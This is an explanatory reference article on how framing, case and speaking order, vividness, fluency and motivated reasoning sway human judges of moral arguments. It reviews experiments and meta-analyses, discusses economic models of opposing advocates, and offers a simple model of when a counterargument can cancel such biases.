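# Framing, order and fluency effects on human judges of moral arguments

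## What counts as an irrelevant influence on a moral verdict

People's moral verdicts can depend on things other than facts and reasons, such as the wording of the question, the order in which cases or speakers come up, a vivid detail, how easy the text is to read, or a wish for a particular answer. In the best-known demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Most students who read how many people each programme would save chose the certain one, and most who read how many would die chose the gamble, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400.

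Here, a judge is anyone who reads or hears a moral case or argument and gives a verdict on it, such as a juror or a student filling out a questionnaire. A verdict is the judge's answer, for instance that an act was wrong or that one policy is better than another. An advocate is a speaker, human or AI, who argues for one verdict whatever its merits. Courts and public debate rely on judges who can see past the way an advocate presents a case, or at least on an opposing advocate who can point it out. Some researchers have proposed having AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, which depends on the same ability.

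Wording covers two kinds of framing. Valence framing describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem. Emphasis framing stresses one consideration in an issue over another, as when a ban on a march is presented as a question of free speech or of public safety. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) count both slight shifts of grammar and wholesale changes to a message as framing.

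A case order effect occurs when the verdict on one case changes because the judge considered another case before it. A speaking order effect occurs when the verdict changes because of which side the judge heard first or last.

Vividness is concrete, pictorial or emotional presentation that adds no relevant fact. Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read or take in, regardless of its content. A clear typeface and having seen the text before both increase it. The related moral repetition effect is the finding that a wrongful act seems less wrong after people have encountered its description several times.

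In motivated reasoning, a judge weighs reasons so as to reach a verdict they already want. The influence comes from the judge and can occur without any action by a speaker.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Calling framing, order or fluency an irrelevant influence implies that it can lead a judge to the wrong verdict, but moral questions rarely have a known correct answer to check the verdict against. A researcher who studies eyewitnesses can compare testimony with a film of the event, but no similar record exists for whether someone may kill one person to save five.

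People disagree about which moral claims are true, but two contradictory beliefs cannot both be right. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) sets out the usual way of using this fact to detect errors. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. A person who calls pulling the lever wrong is committed to calling it wrong when the same story is told in a Scottish accent, because the accent is irrelevant. The same holds whether the story speaks of saving the five or killing the one. If the verdict would have changed with the wording, at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken, and a researcher can know this without knowing which.

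She says that a frame determines a belief when changing only the frame would have led the person to hold an inconsistent belief. Much of the debate about experimental design arises because this definition depends on what someone would have said in a situation that never occurred.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman use a looser standard, treating a factor as biasing if they assume philosophers would not endorse it as legitimate on reflection. This standard is useful for studying motivated reasoning, where the text may stay the same and only the judge's stake in the answer changes.

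A judge who gives the same wrong verdict under both descriptions passes the inconsistency test. So does a judge whose verdict stays the same while her confidence drops, though Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that an effect of framing on the strength of moral intuitions is a problem in its own right. The test also doesn't settle how much inconsistency is too much. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, call that a normative question whose answer can depend on the stakes. Their co-author Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher, has argued since 2008 that framing effects undermine moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton wrote her paper to argue against him, so both sides of this literature have a philosophical position to defend.

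### Are the two versions really the same?

Everything in the test hangs on the claim that the two descriptions are morally equivalent, and critics have attacked that claim from several directions.

Sometimes two versions of a case differ in a way that plausibly matters. Demaree-Cotton lists an experiment in which Jim can save a group of people by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% said that Jim was morally obliged to shoot, but only 19% said that they would be when the story put "you" in his place. Sinnott-Armstrong considers the agent's identity irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because readers know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but none of this about Jim. She seems right that this pair is weaker evidence of an irrelevant influence than a pure change of wording would be.

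A subtler objection is that the choice of description can convey information even when one description logically entails the other. Sher and McKenzie, in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence because speakers choose their words for reasons, which listeners can reasonably try to infer. People are more likely to call a cup half empty if it was full before. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that this is a good rate for the illness. If so, a patient who then views the treatment more favorably is responding to relevant information. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same reading of a standard marketing example, in which labeling ground beef "25% fat" suggests that beef usually has less.

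This defence of the judge fits descriptions of a single thing, such as a treatment or a packet of beef. It fits the disease problem badly, because both programmes get the same wording. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, concede that nobody has shown how a wording common to both options could favour one of them. The defence also weakens when the speaker is an advocate. The neutral doctor's phrase is informative because she would have put it differently had the treatment been poor. A salesman for the treatment would talk about survivors in either case, so the patient learns little from his phrase beyond whose side he is on.

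The psychologist David Mandel raised another objection. He argued that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme better in the version about saving than in the version about deaths. In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated his experiment with about two and a half times as many people in each group. They still found a strong framing effect after adding the word "exactly", so this objection seems to fail.

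In their most searching challenge, McKenzie and colleagues accept that the versions are equivalent but deny that a reversal shows an error. Treating a reversal as an error assumes that the judge's own values make one option best, and people's values are often too imprecise for that. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 with no exact figure in mind. Sartre's student, torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, endorses two duties and has no rule for ranking them. If the wording tips such a person one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, the choices depend on the frame, but neither need be a mistake. The experiments in *Moral preference reversals* (2024) point in a similar direction. Moral judgments reversed fully when the response task changed, which supports the view that people at least sometimes construct these judgments on the spot.

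A change of answer with the wording is easier to defend for choices than for verdicts. A person with no settled preference can choose either programme in the disease problem without contradiction. But if someone calls an act wrong under one wording and would call the same act not wrong under another, one of those verdicts is false, unless moral claims can lack a definite answer. It therefore matters whether an experiment asks for a choice or a verdict. The disease problem asks which programme people favour, so Demaree-Cotton leaves it out of her survey. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count it as a moral judgment because other people's lives are at stake, and McDonald and colleagues include it too.

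Kahneman and Tversky eventually proposed letting the judges decide, after seeing both versions, whether the difference justified different answers. They reported anecdotes of respondents who wished to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite more mixed results from two 1993 experiments by Deborah Frisch. Of the people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other said afterwards that the versions should be treated the same. The rest stood by their different answers.

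Emphasis framing does not meet the equivalence condition, because an advocate who stresses public safety gives a different reason from one who stresses free speech. A judge who responds to that reason may be doing what she should. A shift in her verdict becomes suspect if she already knew both considerations and simply went with the one she had just heard.

### Reading the experiments

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version and the researcher compares the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees all the versions. Most framing research uses between-subjects designs, because a person who sees both versions may notice that they describe the same case and answer consistently.

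A between-subjects experiment never observes an individual changing his mind. Demaree-Cotton proposed reading the gap between groups as the probability that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's verdict, and from about thirty significant effects, most of them order effects, she concluded that people would have kept the same verdict roughly 80% of the time. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference, because the gap gives only the minimum share of people whose verdicts depend on the frame. Suppose 60% of one group permit an act when the text speaks of saving, and 40% of another group permit it when the text speaks of killing. At least 20 people in every hundred must then have verdicts that depend on the wording. But the percentages would be the same if all hundred did, with 60 who permit the act only under "save" and 40 who permit it only under "kill". Demaree-Cotton assumes that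 nobody shifts in the opposite direction from the overall effect, which may often be nearly true, but a between-subjects experiment cannot confirm it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue similarly in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that between-subjects designs alone cannot measure the extent of framing effects.

Within-subjects designs need a baseline, since people contradict themselves even when nothing is reframed. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the characters' names. On the dilemma of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, 10% moved from one side of the rating scale to the other, and on another dilemma 20% did. So if 20% of people switch between two framings shown a week apart, the framing may have had little effect.

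Studies usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 puts about 69% of one group above the other group's average, and a *d* of 0.2 puts about 58% above it, compared with 50% if there is no effect. Within-subjects studies often divide by the standard deviation of people's individual changes instead, and McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of *d* directly.

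A pooled estimate averages many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It carries over any flaws in the published record, most commonly publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to be published more often. McDonald and colleagues checked for this bias by plotting each result against its precision. Results from small studies vary widely by chance, so low results should be about as common among them as high ones, but most of the low ones were missing. When the team filled the gap with 93 imputed results, the pooled *d* for valence framing fell from 0.50 to 0.22. The corrected figure depends on guesses about unseen studies, but the uncorrected one is almost certainly too high.

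A registered replication addresses the same problem at its source. Researchers repeat an earlier experiment after publicly registering a plan that fixes the sample, the measures and the analysis. In the stricter form, a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. The history of priming research shows why such checks are needed. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog recalls that psychologists once grouped framing with priming, the supposed effect of barely noticeable cues on judgment. Priming findings then failed to replicate, while framing effects still look solid.

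### From cases to arguments

Nearly all this evidence comes from short cases, in which people read a few sentences about a trolley or an epidemic and then answer a question. The cases vary less than the number of studies suggests. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a modified version of it.

The effects could be weaker or stronger for arguments than for cases. They could be weaker because an argument gives reasons that the judge can examine, and the judge often knows that the speaker has a side. Demaree-Cotton points to research outside ethics in which framing effects shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes or are personally involved. Trolley cases are strange and the right answer is unclear, so judges may be easier to sway on them than on abortion. The effects could be stronger because a long argument has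 room for many slanted phrases. When Demaree-Cotton wrote, she knew of no study of how several moral frames combine.

In an earlier experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order in which philosophers judged pairs of cases affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. This bears on moral arguments because they are built from principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reasonably call this evidence tentative, because non-philosophers also showed the effect but on a different principle. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite several studies in which a compelling counter-argument led people to change a moral belief, so judges sometimes respond to what a speaker says as well as to how the question is worded.

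Neither kind of finding shows that an influence measured on a case presented alone would be as large inside an argument, let alone after an opponent had replied. That would need separate evidence for each of the five influences. An opponent could easily restate "400 will die" as "200 will be saved", but it is much less obvious what a speaker could say to a judge who finds the other side's text more pleasant to read.

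## Theory: when an opposing speaker can cancel a bias

Economists have worked out most of the formal theory of why it helps to hear two speakers with opposite interests. In their models, the judge lacks facts that the speakers have or can find, and each speaker would rather withhold some of them. In a framing experiment, by contrast, both wordings give the judge the same facts. The theory is still the place to start, because it separates the mistakes an opponent can correct from those that remain after both sides have disclosed everything.

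### Facts that an advocate would rather hide

According to conventional wisdom, competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this is true. In their model, speakers can stay silent but can't lie, because the judge can verify whatever they show her.

A judge can learn the truth from a single biased speaker under some conditions. For example, she might have to decide whether a company wronged its workers when it closed a factory. The company paid them between zero and twelve months' wages, and only it has the records. The judge knows that severance pay matters, that the records exist and that the company wants her to clear it. A company that paid twelve months will show its records, so silence suggests eleven or fewer. A company that paid eleven would then do better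 to show its records than to let the judge suspect something worse, so silence suggests ten or fewer, and the same reasoning continues down to a company that paid nothing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers may be unnecessary in such conditions.

The argument only works if the judge knows which facts are relevant and what the speaker wants, and treats silence as a bad sign. A judge who infers nothing from silence will be too lenient with the company that paid nothing. A second speaker can make up for this if the two sides' interests are sufficiently opposed. A union representative wants to show whatever the company wants to hide, so if both have access to the records, the judge doesn't need to be suspicious or have prior knowledge.

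Milgrom and Roberts did not claim this for all competition. Two cigarette makers, for example, compete for the same customer, but neither wants to talk about lung disease. When rivals share an interest in hiding something, exposing it takes both competition and a sceptical judge.

Few people seem to have the necessary scepticism. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, designed a laboratory experiment in which participants saw biased information and could easily allow for the bias if they understood it. Essentially nobody allowed for it optimally, though their choices were far from random. The experiment had no advocate hiding information, so it bears only indirectly on debates. If judges of moral disputes are similar, correcting a bias depends mostly on the opposing speaker.

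Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) reached a more optimistic result in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*. They modelled a civil trial in which each party spends money producing statistical evidence and shows the jury only some of it. The jurors have a prior bias and mistake what they see for a random sample, but they still reach the decision that full information would support, provided that both parties choose to produce evidence.

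A simplified trial shows how competition between two parties can cancel a bias. Suppose 60% of all the evidence favours the plaintiff, so it costs him less to find a favourable item than it costs the defendant. If the jury decides by the proportion of items on each side, and each party keeps searching until another item isn't worth its cost, the jury will see items in a ratio of 60 to 40, say 60 for the plaintiff and 40 for the defendant. Now suppose the jurors are biased and start as if they had already seen ten items for the plaintiff. He has less to gain from searching and presents 50 items instead of 60, so the jury's tally is still 60 to 40. The correction fails when the bias is so large that the plaintiff needn't produce anything.

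*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* concludes that criticisms of juries for bias or crude reasoning may be overstated. That seems fair for a trial in which evidence takes a lot of money or effort to produce. But someone arguing that an act was wrong can usually write another paragraph with almost no effort, so the side the bias favours has no reason to argue less.

### Advocates who have to look for evidence

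In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the speakers already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to get someone to find the facts in *Advocates*. Tirole (1993) had sketched the argument in a lecture, *The Internal Organization of Government*, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) later set out the model step by step in *Sequential Advocacy*.

A decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. There may be a good case for A and, independently, a good case for B. If only one case exists, that policy is best, and if both or neither exist, the status quo is best. An investigator who puts effort K into one case finds hard evidence with probability x. Nobody can forge the evidence. Outsiders cannot verify effort or evidence, so the investigator's pay can depend only on the decision, like that of a lawyer who earns more if the client wins.

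Suppose one person looks into both cases. If she finds evidence for both A and B, the findings cancel and the status quo stays, just as if she had found nothing. For example, let x be 40% and suppose she earns a bonus whenever the decision is A or B. Looking into one case gives her a 40% chance of the bonus. Looking into both gives her a 48% chance, which is the chance of finding evidence for exactly one (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search doubles her effort but raises her chance of the bonus by only eight percentage points, so she will do it only if the bonus is at least 12.5K. At that bonus, she expects to earn 6K for work that costs her 2K. If x is 50%, the second search adds nothing to her chances, so no bonus of this kind will persuade her to do it.

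Now suppose one advocate looks only for evidence for A and earns a bonus only if A wins, and another does the same for B. Each wins when she finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2K is enough to make each of them search, because she then expects to earn K, which is what her effort costs. The decision-maker pays 2K on average for both searches, a third of what one person would have to be paid to do both.

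Beniers and colleagues added time to the model. If the advocate for A finds evidence early, the advocate for B can no longer win outright and can only hope to restore the status quo. She will keep working only if she is also paid for that outcome, but then she may collect the money without having done anything. Having the advocates work one after the other avoids much of this cost. In European budgeting, for example, ministries often ask for money first and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Beniers and colleagues did not consider a judge who is swayed by who speaks last, and such a judge would reduce the saving.

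### Evidence that both sides have already disclosed

Neither theory deals with a judge who has all the evidence and gives it the wrong weight. Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge understands the evidence she receives but fails to notice what is missing. Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker chooses correctly once the evidence is in. In his lecture, Tirole supposed that the best decision given the information somehow follows, called this a strong assumption, and set it aside as tangential to his argument. Even Froeb and Kobayashi's jurors, who are prejudiced and misunderstand where the evidence came from, count each item correctly.

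Framing breaks that assumption. In the disease problem, nobody hides anything. A judge who hears "200 will be saved" can work out for herself that 400 will die, so an opponent who points this out gives her no new information. If the reply changes her verdict, neither model explains why. The disclosure result does apply when an advocate leaves out a consideration, as long as the judge can recognise its relevance on hearing it. An opponent can then help by raising it, as Milgrom and Roberts describe.

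Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen move beyond these assumptions in *Strategic Interpretations*. They model a speaker who can influence both what a message contains and how the listener understands it. The speaker always wants the listener to accept, and the model has no opposing speaker.

### Methods that serve either side

Giving both sides a turn helps more with some methods of persuasion than with others. In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, which are stronger in the hands of people who are right, from symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone. His example of an asymmetric weapon is logical debate, at least in ideal conditions where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, because the side that is right will have better evidence to present. His symmetric weapons include violence,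 rhetoric and documentaries. A health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research that the company paid for. Alexander assumes that if both hire good film-makers, the films will be equally convincing whatever the facts.

He concludes that a side relying on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence", about half the time in the long run. He would still use them, because the other side will use them too.

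Froeb and Kobayashi's result depends on an asymmetry of this kind, since the party with the better case finds evidence more easily. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* credits Davis Kingsley with the warning that an asymmetry can also favor the party with the worse case. For example, a misleading slogan can take five seconds to say and five minutes to correct.

Alexander's distinction has two limits when applied to a single debate. His 50% is an average over many contests, so it does not help a defendant whose prosecutor happened to be the better speaker. Also, all the weapons he discusses push the audience towards whoever uses them. An influence could instead push the judge in the same direction whichever side uses it, and then giving both sides equal access would make matters worse.

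### A model of presentation effects

The following model is original to this reference and deliberately crude. Each judge's leaning is the sum of the merit of the case, the effects of presentation and her individual differences from other judges. Merit is how strongly the relevant facts and reasons favour approval. She approves of the act if her leaning is above zero and condemns it if it is below zero. Individual differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the share of judges who approve is Φ(merit + presentation), where Φ(z) is the share of that distribution below z.

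If the merits are even and presentation has no effect, approval is Φ(0), or 50%. Suppose the advocate for approval uses a frame worth 0.22 standard deviations, McDonald and colleagues' estimate for valence framing after correcting for publication bias. Approval rises to Φ(0.22), or about 59%. If the opponent replies with an equally strong counterframe, the two effects cancel and approval returns to 50%. Cancelling requires that both speakers can use the technique, that it favours whoever uses it, and that it is about as strong for each side.

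If the opponent has no comparable counterframe, approval stays at 59%. The facts may not support one, and in that case a fair amount of speaking time does not reduce the effect. Many real cases will fall between full cancellation and none. If the opponent has a counterframe worth only 0.10, approval ends at Φ(0.12), about 55%.

A common effect pushes the judge in the same direction whichever speaker causes it. The moral repetition effect suggests an example, though the number here is invented. Suppose each retelling of a wrongful act lowers the judge's leaning towards condemnation by 0.10. The defender describes the act to excuse it, and condemnation falls from 50% to Φ(−0.10), about 46%. The accuser can hardly avoid describing it again to condemn it, and condemnation falls to Φ(−0.20), about 42%. Her retelling has moved the judge further from the verdict she is arguing for, though her reasons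 may outweigh this loss.

The last possibility is a judge-held effect, which exists before anyone speaks. If approving of the act would suit the judge, she may start with a leaning of 0.30 towards approval, which gives a 62% chance that she approves. Two speeches of equal strength cancel out and leave her at 62%. An advocate who knew about the leaning could try to make a stronger speech, but so could the opposing advocate. In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, litigants correct such a bias only because the favoured party saves money by gathering less evidence.

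### Returning to 50% and tracking merit

In these examples, 50% approval is the right result only because the merits are even. If merit favours approval by 0.50, 69% of judges approve without any effect of presentation. A frame that shifts judges by 0.22 against approval lowers that to 61%, and an equal frame in favour restores it to 69%. If approval instead came out at 50% after both sides spoke, the debate would look balanced, but the better case would have lost its advantage. Judges who ignored both speakers and tossed a coin would also come out at 50% in every dispute, and no frame would affect them.

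To test whether verdicts after an exchange depend on the merits of the case, an experimenter therefore has to vary those merits as well as the frames. She could add a fact that nearly everyone accepts as relevant, such as the harmed person's consent, and see whether approval changes as much as it does without framing. On moral questions, this is probably the closest substitute for checking verdicts against the truth.

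The model adds merit and presentation together, so it may make cancelling look easier than it is. Two attention-grabbing frames might leave the judge with less attention for the merits. If merit then counted for only a fifth of its proper weight, a case with an advantage of 0.50 would win 54% approval instead of 69%, even though the frames had cancelled perfectly. Two conflicting descriptions could instead prompt the judge to look past both of them at the case. Only experiments on counterframes can show which happens.

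Differences in skill matter even when neither side has the better speakers on average. Suppose that the better case has an advantage of 0.20, and that the gap between the two speakers' skill varies from dispute to dispute with a standard deviation of 0.50. A majority of judges will then side with the better case in about 66% of disputes. If the standard deviation is only 0.20, the figure is about 84%. Alexander's 50% is the extreme case, in which merit has no effect.

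Opposite shifts can also cancel out in a group average. If some judges follow only the first frame and equally many follow only the reply, approval returns to 50% even though the wording still decides many of the verdicts. That would matter far more to someone whose case goes before a single judge than to a pollster.

### Ways to counter an effect

An opposing speaker can counter a framing effect by giving the other description of the same outcome. If one speaker has said how many people will live, the other can say how many will die and point out that the outcome is the same. A judge who sees this may disregard the wording altogether, in which case the two descriptions needn't be equally striking. This doesn't work when the bias comes from the judge having heard a story too often, because there is no other description to give.

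The opposing speaker can also point out the bias and leave the judge to correct for it, but then the judge has to know how large the effect is. If the judge discounts a frame worth 0.22 by 0.40, she overcorrects and approval drops to 43%. An advocate could equally make the same accusation against an opponent who has described the case fairly.

Answering in kind means meeting one slanted presentation with another, such as a moving story with another moving story. This can work even if nobody understands the bias, but the two presentations must be about equally strong. An opponent can't answer a one-sided effect in kind because they have no matching slant to use, and answering a common effect in kind does harm.

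Finally, whoever runs the proceedings could have both sides submit plain text, limit how often anyone describes the act, or pick a judge with no stake in the answer. Choosing the speaking order at random is fair to both sides in advance and keeps either from gaining an advantage over many disputes, but one side still speaks last in each dispute, so the order can still bias the judge.

Courts already use procedure in this way. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in *From the Cutting Room Floor* (Bet On It) that Anglo-American judges weigh how much a piece of evidence proves against how much it may prejudice the jury. They can therefore exclude graphic photographs of a murder victim, and they rarely let jurors hear about a defendant's earlier crimes. Such rules make sense for jurors who would give the photograph too much weight, though the jurors also lose whatever it legitimately proves. The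 rules make little sense for the judges in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, who never do worse for seeing another true fact.

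## Experiments on how a moral question is worded

An opponent who restates an outcome in other words can help only if the original wording affected the judge. The standard evidence that wording has an effect is the disease problem, and what it can show depends on its details.

Tversky and Kahneman asked respondents to imagine that the United States is preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and that scientists have worked out exactly what each of two programmes would do. One group read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that under Program C "400 people will die", while Program D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of those who read about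 lives saved favoured the certain programme, against 22% of those who read about deaths. The answer therefore depended on the wording for at least half of the respondents, and possibly for nearly all of them.

In both versions people avoid risk over gains and take risks over losses. Few moral disputes have this form, since someone arguing that an act was wrong seldom asks the judge to choose between a certain result and a gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested something closer to an ordinary dispute. Half of their participants read dilemmas worded in terms of killing, and the other half read the same dilemmas, with identical outcomes, worded in terms of saving. In the trolley case with the lever and the side-track, more people agreed to pull the lever when the text described this as saving the five than when it described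 it as killing the one, though both groups knew that five people would live and one would die.

Opposing advocates do much the same with a disputed act, one talking about the victim and the other about the people rescued. But Demaree-Cotton leaves both this experiment and the disease problem out of her survey because they ask for a choice.

### What the pooled evidence shows

For their meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues screened 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment had to describe the same moral situation once in positive terms and once in negative terms, without changing the situation's expected outcome. They included questions about treating someone else but not about the participants' own medical care.

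If judges would otherwise split evenly, the pooled *d* of 0.50 for between-subjects experiments means that about 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other. After correction for publication bias, *d* is 0.22, which means about 54% and 46%. Tversky and Kahneman's original result, the most famous demonstration, converts to a *d* of roughly 1.4, far above the average of 0.55 for experiments that used their disease problem unchanged.

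Effects also varied between experiments by more than chance would produce. Based on the team's estimate of this variation, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1.1. The obvious explanations accounted for little of the variation. The average effect was similar for students and non-students (0.52 and 0.46), and nearly identical for online and laboratory experiments. It was 0.43 for scenarios without a threat to life and 0.51 for those with one. That difference was not statistically significant, but one of the two groups had only 25 results, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

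Only 36 of the 243 effect sizes come from anything other than the disease problem and its variants. The averages that McDonald and colleagues give for the larger groups imply a *d* of about 0.28 for those 36, before any correction for publication bias. This is a rough guess, because it weights each effect size equally and their statistical model does not. Still, it suggests that the overall figure describes the disease problem better than it describes moral judgment in general. The selection rules also exclude experiments that ask people for a choice instead of a moral judgment, which is odd because a strict reading would remove the disease problem and most of the evidence with it.

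The correction for publication bias, called trim and fill, also needs to be interpreted with some care. It starts from the lopsided plot of results against their precision, removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, and recalculates the average. It then puts the removed studies back, along with an invented mirror image of each. Here the invented results made up more than a quarter of the final set.

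Trim and fill assumes that studies are missing because they found small effects. But McDonald and colleagues also found results clustered along the threshold for statistical significance. They suspect that journals preferred significant results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they got one. Trim and fill does not model either practice, so 0.22 could still be too high. It could also be too low, if the small studies had a legitimate reason for finding larger effects. It is probably too low for the disease problem, given the strong effect in Simmons and Nelson's larger replication. For the other 36 results, there is little evidence either way.

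### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue against intuitionism. He claims that if people form moral judgments in circumstances where those judgments are unreliable, and ought to know this, then the judgments need support from other beliefs. He adds that judgments subject to framing effects are unreliable, that many moral judgments are subject to them, and that people ought to know it. He concludes that moral judgments need such support in many circumstances.

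Demaree-Cotton accepts the principle about reliability but objects to the next step. She thinks what matters is the probability that the frame decided the verdict, so showing that framing has some effect on a judgment is not enough. She estimates this probability from the gap between groups, which gives only an average. If 90% of people call an act right under one wording and 20% under another, the average probability is 70%. On her assumptions, the 10% who condemn the act under the favourable wording would condemn it under either, while for those who approve under that wording, there is a 78% chance that the wording decided their verdict. Because people don't know in advance which group they will fall into, Demaree-Cotton thinks the average is the right number to use.

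Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is unjustified if the believer should put the chance of error as high as 45%, and she argues that the average of about 20% in her survey is well below this. The same method gives 50% for the disease problem, which is one reason it matters whether that problem elicits a moral judgment. The philosopher Joshua May similarly argues that framing changes only a minority of judgments, and only slightly. In reply, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, criticise his estimates and argue that framing effects would cast doubt on moral judgments even if the estimates were correct.

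However, the share of verdicts that depend on the frame is not the same as the error rate. Andow notes that 80% consistency does not amount to 80% reliability, because people can be consistently wrong. If a moral question has a definite answer, a judge whose verdict depends on the frame is right under one wording and wrong under the other. She will be wrong half the time if she is equally likely to meet either wording. So if 20% of verdicts depend on the frame, framing guarantees an error rate of only 10%. For framing alone to guarantee Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% error rate, 90% of verdicts would have to depend on it. Andow points out more generally that framing evidence by itself can never show moral intuitions to be less than 50% reliable. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion therefore needs other sources of error, and McDonald and colleagues do describe valence framing as only one of many biases.

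Demaree-Cotton notes that her data cannot show whether the 20% average means that everyone's verdict depends on the wording a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always swayed and the rest never are. She suspects the truth lies in between. The difference matters to a court or debate organiser because screening judges would help a great deal in the second case and hardly at all in the first.

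Andow's main argument is that counting verdicts misses some of the harm framing does. For example, John and Jane might both think it wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement, and both think that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, and Jane the reverse. They would answer "yes" to the same questions, but would probably design quite different benefits systems. A frame that changes only the strength of a conviction can therefore change a later conclusion.

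The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake has pointed out that hardly anyone thinks the death of the man on the footbridge counts for nothing. People who would push him and people who would not both give weight to his death and to the lives that pushing him would save, but they differ over which matters more. An advocate who makes the killing seem slightly less serious may therefore decide the case without changing the judge's mind about whether killing is bad.

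Andow suggests that philosophers could consider only whether an intuition supports or opposes a claim, and ignore how strong it is. He admits that this may be hard, since people may weigh their intuitions without noticing. A judge of two good arguments could hardly do this, because her job is to compare their strength.

### Verdicts that change for no reason

People's verdicts also change when the wording stays the same. In the experiment that gave people the same six dilemmas twice, a week apart, on average 14% of participants switched sides of the scale on a given dilemma. Nearly half never switched on any dilemma. The changes were spread across many people who switched on one or two dilemmas, rather than concentrated in a small group.

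The switching looks more like wavering than considered changes of mind, which could be harmless. Most of the participants returned for a third session, and those who had switched sides before were more likely to switch again. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches.

Drift of this kind cannot explain the gap between two groups who read different wordings, because random switches in both directions roughly cancel. A nine-point gap between large groups is a real effect of the wording. A single judge, though, may be about as likely to change an answer for no clear reason as because of a modest frame. An opponent can argue against a frame, but not against random variation in a judge's decisions from one day to another.

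### Whether the words carry information

McDonald and colleagues reply briefly to the objection that different wordings give people different information. They say that one would have to examine it case by case, and that it would not change their estimates because it concerns what the effects mean, not how large they are. Both points seem right, though the second is little help to anyone who wants to use the estimates as a measure of error.

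The objection is weak against the disease problem but stronger against the trolley wordings. "Killing the one" and "saving the five" each describe a single option, and someone who calls pulling a lever "killing" has probably already condemned it. A participant who is unsure of the answer might reasonably treat the wording as a hint, just as Sher and McKenzie think a patient may do with a doctor's choice of words. In that case, part of what Petrinovich and O'Neill measured could be deference to whoever wrote the question.

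An experimenter could test why wording affects judgments about trolley problems by telling participants that a coin toss decided which wording they would get. If the effect comes from the wording hinting at the experimenter's opinion, it should disappear, because a wording chosen at random gives no such hint. If people are responding to the description itself, the effect should remain.

If the speaker is an advocate and the judge allows for the speaker's interest, any part of the effect that comes from the hint should disappear even without an opponent. Esponda and Vespa's experiment is a reason to doubt that the judge will allow for it.

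### The question put to the judge

The experiments so far changed the description of the case, but experimenters can also change the question that follows it. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) cites an old finding from attitude surveys that people are reluctant to forbid something but ready not to allow it, although the two mean the same thing.

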